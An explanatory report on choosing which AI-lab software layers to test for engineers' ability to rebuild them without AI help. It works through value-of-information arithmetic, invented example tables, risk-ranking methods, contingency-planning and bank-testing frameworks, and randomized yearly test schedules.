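A rebuild test is worth running only if its result could change what the laboratory does next. The laboratory can leave the layer alone if people pass and restore the skill if they fail, for example by giving two engineers time to practise writing the layer without AI. If it would restore the skill whatever the result, it can skip the test and save the days it would take.

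### What a test is worth

A laboratory can estimate the value of a test from three guesses: p, the chance that people cannot rebuild the layer; L, the expected loss if they can't and the laboratory does nothing about it; and c, the work needed to restore the skill. L and c are in person-days, and L already includes the chance that the laboratory will need the rebuild. For example, if that chance is one in ten over the next three years, and being unable to rebuild would then cause a loss equivalent to 1,000 person-days, L is 100. The laboratory should consider restoring a skill only if c is smaller than L.

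Without a test, the laboratory has two options. It can do nothing, which costs pL on average, or restore the skill just in case, which costs c. It should choose whichever is cheaper. After a perfect test, it pays c only if the skill is missing, so it pays pc on average. The value of the test is the difference:

value = min(pL, c) − pc

This is the value before subtracting the cost of the test itself. With L = 100 and c = 20, it depends on p as follows.

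| p | Doing nothing | Restoring just in case | Average cost after a test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 | 20 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 20 | 18 | 2 |

A test is most valuable when p equals c / L, here 0.2, because doing nothing and restoring the skill then have the same expected cost. At p = 0.02 the skill is almost certainly there, so a test would rarely change the decision. At p = 0.9 the skill is almost certainly lost, and the laboratory should restore it without a test.

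Decision analysts call this the value of perfect information. Probability Management's *Introduction to the Value of Information And the XLTree™ Software* illustrates it with a 10% chance of rain, a suit that rain would ruin and a $25 umbrella. Going without the umbrella costs $10 on average, which implies a loss of $100 if it rains. Someone with a perfect forecast would buy the umbrella only on rainy days, at an average cost of $2.50. The forecast is therefore worth $7.50, which matches the formula's min(10, 25) − 2.5.

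An average is a poor guide for people who would pay extra to avoid a disaster. For such people, *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* describes two measures of what information is worth, which are how much it raises their expected utility and the most they should pay for it. A laboratory could more simply use a larger L for layers it could not tolerate losing.

### A worked example

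The numbers below are invented. A laboratory would have to replace them with its own guesses, based on who has worked on each layer without AI, how serious a failure there would be, and how long similar work has taken. The last column divides the value of each test by the work it requires.

| Layer | p | L | c | Without a test | Value | Test cost | Value per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
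| Evaluation harness | 0.2 | 400 | 50 | Restore | 40 | 15 | 2.7 |
| Inference engine | 0.4 | 400 | 80 | Restore | 48 | 20 | 2.4 |
| Checkpoint system | 0.2 | 200 | 30 | Restore | 24 | 10 | 2.4 |
| Optimizer | 0.2 | 100 | 15 | Restore | 12 | 5 | 2.4 |
| Model code | 0.1 | 250 | 30 | Do nothing | 22 | 10 | 2.2 |
| Parallelism | 0.5 | 300 | 100 | Restore | 50 | 25 | 2.0 |
| Data pipeline | 0.3 | 90 | 40 | Do nothing | 15 | 10 | 1.5 |
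| Tokenizer | 0.05 | 80 | 10 | Do nothing | 3.5 | 5 | 0.7 |
| Kernels | 0.8 | 200 | 100 | Restore | 20 | 30 | 0.7 |

Tests of the tokenizer and the kernels aren't worth the time they take. The laboratory can skip the tokenizer because people can probably still write it. People probably can't write the kernels, so the laboratory should spend the 100 days training people to write them and test the result later.

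Suppose the laboratory has 60 person-days for tests. Working down the table, it can test the evaluation harness, inference engine, checkpoint system, optimizer and model code, which together take exactly 60. Without any tests, choosing the option that takes less work for every layer would use 431 person-days on average. The five tests cut that to 285, or 345 including the tests themselves, so the laboratory saves 86 person-days.

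Parallelism is narrowly left out of the tests, but the laboratory still has to decide what to do about it. Without a test, the least demanding option is 100 days of training that has an even chance of being unnecessary. A test would take 25 days and save 50 on average, so the laboratory should extend its 60-day budget if it can. Keeping to 60 days makes sense only if something other than money is short, such as people who can prepare and mark the tests.

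#### What happens if the guesses are wrong?

Nobody knows p to the nearest tenth, so the laboratory should change its guesses one at a time and see whether the choice changes.

| Changed guess | New value | Best use of the 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| Model code: p is 0.05, not 0.1 | 11 | The data pipeline replaces model code |
| Parallelism: p is 0.35, not 0.5 | 65 | Evaluation harness, inference engine and parallelism |
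| Inference engine: p is 0.8, not 0.4 | 16 | Evaluation harness, checkpoint system, model code and parallelism |
| Kernels: p is 0.5, not 0.8 | 50 | No change, though the test is now worth its cost |
| Tokenizer: p is 0.1, not 0.05 | 7 | No change, though the test is now worth its cost |

The evaluation harness stays in every time, and it would stay in even if its own p were half or double the original guess. The laboratory can be fairly confident about including it, but much less confident about whether to include model code.

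The laboratory should try values of p between its low and high guesses, because the test can be worth more there than at either end. For parallelism, the test is worth 50 when p is 0.25 or 0.5, but about 67 when p is one third.

Doubling L would not change the value of the test for any of the six layers marked "Restore". The laboratory would restore those skills anyway, so the test can save only the cost of unnecessary training. For example, engineers may disagree about whether losing the inference engine would be terrible or merely very bad, but both views lead to the same choice, so it would be more useful to find out who can still write one.

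L matters more when a test can miss a problem. Suppose a team that can't really rebuild the evaluation harness still passes with probability f, perhaps because its version has a silent fault that the checks don't cover. The laboratory then wrongly leaves the layer alone and bears the loss. With the numbers above, the value of the test becomes:

value = 40 − 70f

The test is worth 33 if f is 0.1 and 19 if f is 0.3. If f is above about 0.57, the laboratory should ignore a pass and restore the skill anyway. For a layer with a large L, spending a few extra days on better checks may therefore be worth more than testing another layer.

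The formula also leaves out what people relearn while trying and failing to rebuild a layer. Restoring the skill afterwards may therefore cost less than c. This makes tests somewhat more attractive than they appear in the table, particularly where the laboratory expects failure.

### Layers that depend on each other

Some tests need the same preparation. Tests of the kernels, the model code and the inference engine all need a slow version of the model that the laboratory trusts. Suppose this version takes 6 days to prepare, and the table counts those days separately for each of the three tests. The optimizer and checkpoint tests both need a recorded training run, which takes 4 days to prepare. If the laboratory does each preparation only once, the five chosen tests take 50 days instead of 60, and it can add the data pipeline. Sharing the slow version also cuts the kernel test from 30 days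 to 24, which is still more than its value of 20.

The order also matters. If the laboratory doesn't trust its existing model code, it has to rebuild and check a simple version before it can use that version to judge a kernel or an inference engine. A laboratory that picks layers from the table without considering these dependencies could schedule a test that nobody can mark.

Some layers are worth testing only together. Suppose the laboratory needs two layers to return to an earlier model, and would lose 100 if it could rebuild only one. People have a 50% chance of being unable to rebuild each layer, independently of the other, and restoring the skill to rebuild either layer costs 60.

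- **No test:** doing nothing costs 75 on average, because there is a 75% chance that at least one skill is missing. Restoring one skill or both would cost more.
- **One test:** if people fail, restoring that skill costs 60 and still leaves a 50% chance of losing 100, which makes 110, so the laboratory is better off accepting the loss of 100. If they pass, its best option is to accept the 50% risk from the other layer, which costs 50. The average is 75 again, so the test was worth nothing.
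- **Both tests:** people pass both with a probability of 25%, and the laboratory pays nothing. With a probability of 50% they fail one, and it pays 60 to restore that skill. With a probability of 25% they fail both, and it accepts the loss of 100. The average is 55, so the pair of tests is worth 20.

Scoring layers only one at a time would miss this, so the laboratory should also list useful groups of layers as candidates, each with its own value and its own requirements for time and people. The thin end-to-end rebuild should be one of these candidates.

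### Would multiplying ranks be simpler?

A laboratory that already uses failure mode and effects analysis may want to reuse its 1-to-10 ranks for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. Engineers multiply the three ranks to get a risk priority number and deal with the highest numbers first.

The method is quick, but the multiplication has no sound basis. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) lists four problems:

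- The ranks show only an order. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but nobody has shown that it is twice as bad, so a product of ranks doesn't measure anything.
- The scale has gaps. The highest possible score is 1,000, and the next is 900.
- Very different failures can get the same score.
- Small changes can have very different effects. Raising one rank from 9 to 10 adds 1 to the score if the other two ranks are 1, but 100 if they are both 10.

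*Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022) gives an example from the car industry of two very different failures with the same score. Ranks of 10, 6 and 2 multiply to the same score as ranks of 2, 6 and 10, but the first failure could threaten someone's life, while customers would barely notice the second.

In a 2019 joint handbook, the American and German carmakers' associations replaced multiplication with a table. Engineers look up the three ranks in the table to get a high, medium or low priority, with severity given the most weight and detection the least. Barsalou's life-threatening failure gets high priority and the trivial one gets low. When the priority is high, engineers must either act or write down why the existing precautions are enough.

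The new table doesn't necessarily create more work. Barsalou simulated 10,000 combinations of ranks and compared the table with a rule that requires action at a score of 100 or more. The table led to the same number of actions as the rule if engineers acted on both high and medium priorities, and fewer if they acted only on high ones.

A laboratory that wants a quick method should use such a table instead of a product. But neither method includes the chance that people have lost the skill. Kernels could rank near the top on severity and detection even when everyone already knows that nobody can write them. The ranks can help people estimate L, but they can't show whether the laboratory would learn anything new from a test.

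### Starting from critical functions

Another approach starts with what the organisation has to keep doing. NIST's *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (2010), from the American standards agency, describes three steps:

1. List the processes that a system supports, and decide how long the organisation could manage without each.
2. List everything needed to resume them, including staff, equipment, software and data, and how these depend on each other.
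3. Set the order in which to restore the parts.

The times below are invented to show how a laboratory might do this.

| Function | Longest tolerable gap | Layers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Return to an earlier model | 1 day | Checkpoint system, tokenizer, inference engine |
| Judge whether a new model is safe | 2 weeks | Evaluation harness, tokenizer, inference engine |
| Train a corrected model | 3 months | All except the evaluation harness |

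NIST distinguishes how long an organisation can do without a process from how long it can do without one part of it. The limit for the part is normally shorter, because people still have work to do after the part is back. If the organisation can do without the process for 24 hours and checking the earlier model takes 6, the inference engine has to be running again within 18.

For the first function, the laboratory needs a stored copy that it has practised restoring rather than a rebuild test, because no team is likely to rebuild an inference engine in 18 hours. NIST likewise prefers prevention to recovery where prevention is feasible and affordable. A rebuild test makes sense for the other two functions, where people would have weeks or months.

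European banks use a similar method to decide what to include in a simulated cyberattack. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) defines a critical or important function partly as one whose disruption would materially damage a bank's finances or the continuity of its services. The bank chooses the functions to test, its management body should approve the choice, and the authority overseeing the test validates it. The framework suggests a maximum of about ten functions. For every system that supports them, the bank sets at least one goal for the attackers, such as changing the system's data.

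The bank must also explain why it left out any of its other critical functions. In EU law, *Annex II Content of the scope specification document* (Official Journal of the EU, 2025) requires the same explanation. An AI laboratory should likewise explain why it left out a layer, because a reviewer can check a written reason such as "two engineers rewrote it by hand in March" but can easily overlook a layer that is merely missing from a list.

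Scoping by function brings in parts outside the nine layers, but it gives little help in choosing between layers, since training a corrected model in the example needs eight of the nine. A laboratory could use critical functions to list the candidates and estimate L, then choose among the candidates by the value of testing each one.

### Preparing only for the test

If the test covers the same five layers every year, staff will practise those five and neglect the rest. *Teacher Incentives* (2010) reports something similar in Kenyan schools that rewarded teachers for exam results. Scores rose on the exams linked to the rewards but not on unrelated exams. Teachers held more test-preparation sessions, but their attendance and the homework they set didn't change.

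An engineer who prepares for the test by practising until she can rebuild the evaluation harness has the skill the laboratory wanted. Preparation becomes a problem when people learn the details of one particular task or stop practising everything else.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission found that emergency drills at nuclear power stations had become predictable (NRC, 2011). In almost every major exercise, staff were not allowed to stop the accident before radiation escaped, the release began after they had declared the highest level of emergency, and it ended before the exercise did. Staff were learning to expect a sequence that a real accident probably wouldn't follow.

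The rule kept part of the exercise constant and varied the rest. Each exercise, held every two years, had to give staff the chance to show their key skills. Over an eight-year cycle, the scenarios also had to include an attack on the plant, an emergency that became serious very quickly, and one with little or no release of radiation. A laboratory could likewise test in every rebuild whether people can resume a training run, but change where the run stops, how many GPUs remain and which file is damaged.

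#### When should the choice be secret?

Secrecy seems the obvious answer to selective preparation, but it can backfire. Lazear (2004), in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, compares exams with police on a road. Let Z be the miles of road, G the number of miles the police can watch, K the fine and V what a driver gains by speeding on one mile. If drivers don't know where the police are, they obey the limit everywhere when

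K × G / Z > V

and speed everywhere when the expected fine is smaller than V. If there are too few police for secrecy to work, announcing their positions at least makes drivers slow down on those miles, provided that K is larger than V.

The same reasoning applies to engineers. Suppose a team needs 3 days a year to stay in practice on one layer, and must spend 12 days retraining if it fails a test. If the laboratory secretly picks one of three layers to test each year, a team that doesn't practise can expect to spend an average of 12 / 3 = 4 days a year retraining, so practising is worthwhile. If the laboratory picks one of six, the average falls to 2 days, and the teams have no incentive to practise any layer.

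The laboratory can restore the incentive by testing more layers or by openly excluding some. Lazear's more general model includes the second option, with some items excluded and the rest equally likely to be tested. Openly excluding a layer helps because it makes each remaining layer more likely to be tested.

Lazear also concludes that announcing a test is better when the material is hard to learn. If staying in practice with kernels takes 8 days a year, an expected loss of 4 days from a random draw won't persuade anyone to practise, but a certain loss of 12 days from an announced test will. The laboratory should therefore announce kernel tests in advance and use random draws for easier layers.

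Lazear's model covers the incentives that tests create, and he notes that the information they provide would need a different model. The model also assumes that failure is punished. Punishing engineers for failing would encourage them to hide what they can't do, so the only consequence should be time to retrain. Bank tests under TIBER-EU, for example, have no pass or fail. Engineers may also practise out of pride or interest, which would make random draws work better than the model predicts.

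Some research also supports concentrated random checks. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) showed in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* that random bursts of intense policing can be part of the best strategy for several police objectives, and they found support for the theory in Belgian traffic data. Testing engineers differs from policing drivers, but the result favours testing a few layers thoroughly over testing all of them superficially.

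### A core, a rotation and a skipped group

Airlines already combine fixed and rotating topics in pilot training. *RMT.0599 Update of ORO.FC*, a presentation for the European regulator EASA (Arenas, 2021), describes topics that pilots repeat every six months, every year or every three years. The British version of the rule, the UK CAA's *ORO.FC.232 EBT programme assessment and training topics*, requires airlines to choose topics using safety and operational data.

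One of EASA's reasons for the change was that pilots in accidents had held valid proficiency checks. That alone is weak evidence against the old checks, since airline pilots need a valid check to fly. The other reason Arenas gives, that the old training had not kept up with newer aircraft and their risks, is stronger.

With the invented numbers above, the laboratory's yearly plan could look like this:

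| Group | Layers | Days a year |
|---|---|---|
| Core, tested every year | Evaluation harness, inference engine | 35 |
| Rotation, one set drawn at random | Set A: parallelism | 25 |
| | Set B: checkpoint system, optimizer, model code | 25 |
| | Set C: data pipeline, and a short test of the most-used kernels | 25 |
| Skipped until a review date | Tokenizer | 0 |

The evaluation harness and inference engine are in the core because losing them would be the most serious and because a pass goes out of date. p is zero after people pass a perfect test, but it rises again as staff leave and the code changes. While p is small, a new test is worth p × (L − c), so it is worth running once p exceeds the test's cost divided by L − c. That threshold is 15 / 350, or about 4%, for the evaluation harness and 20 / 320, or about 6%, for the inference engine. If p rises by 10 percentage points a year, both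 are due for another test within eight months. Parallelism is due after 15 months and the data pipeline after two years.

The random draw should wait until the third year. In the first year, the laboratory can test the five layers it chose and train people to write kernels. In the second, it can repeat the core and test parallelism, which again takes 60 days. After that, it can draw one set a year, but it should announce the kernel test in advance whenever Set C comes up, because writing kernels takes so much practice.

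A draw with equal chances could leave one set out for a long time. With three sets, each has a 30% chance of missing three draws in a row. The laboratory can reduce this risk by giving each set one ticket, plus one for each yearly draw it has missed since it was last chosen. If Set A is drawn in the first year, it has one ticket the next year and the others have two each, so its chance is 20% and theirs are 40% each. Staff can't rule out a repeat, but a neglected set becomes more likely to come up.

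Each skipped layer needs a written reason and a review date, and it moves into the rotation if the reason no longer holds. The laboratory can sort vendor components into the same three groups, using the kind of test it has chosen for each one.

#### Who should draw it?

The engineers who know the layers best should supply the guesses for p and c, but they have an interest in which layers are tested. A team may give its own layer a low p out of confidence, or because it doesn't want to spend two weeks on a test. The laboratory can ask several people, including some from other teams, to guess separately, and compare their guesses with the test results each year.

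Senior management should approve the groups, and someone outside the engineering organisation should validate them and the reasons for skipping a layer. For banks, the authority overseeing the test does the validation. AI laboratories have no obvious equivalent for rebuild tests, so an external assessor or a safety committee of the board could do it.

An internal auditor who doesn't report to the head of engineering could make the draw. Rolling a die in front of witnesses is enough for three equal sets, and numbered slips work if the sets have different numbers of tickets. The auditor should not use an AI model or a program written by one, since the laboratory may be preparing for a time when it doesn't trust AI models. The draw should happen after the groups, tasks and pass marks are final, so that nobody can make a task easier after learning which set was drawn.

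The auditor should also draw the participants at random from everyone who would be available in an emergency. If managers choose, they will probably send their best engineer, and the result will show what that engineer can do. A random draw gives a fairer estimate of p. TIBER-EU goes further and keeps the test secret from the bank's defenders, so that only a small control team knows about it. A rebuild test can't stay secret once people have started work, but the laboratory can withhold the result of the draw until the day before.

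Because these tests take so much work, banks normally run them every three years, which is the longest interval EU law allows for the institutions it covers (Regulation Tomorrow, 2025). A rebuild test of a few layers is smaller, and AI software changes quickly, so a yearly round is reasonable. After each round, the laboratory should update p for every layer, including those it didn't test, and work out the groups again before the next draw.
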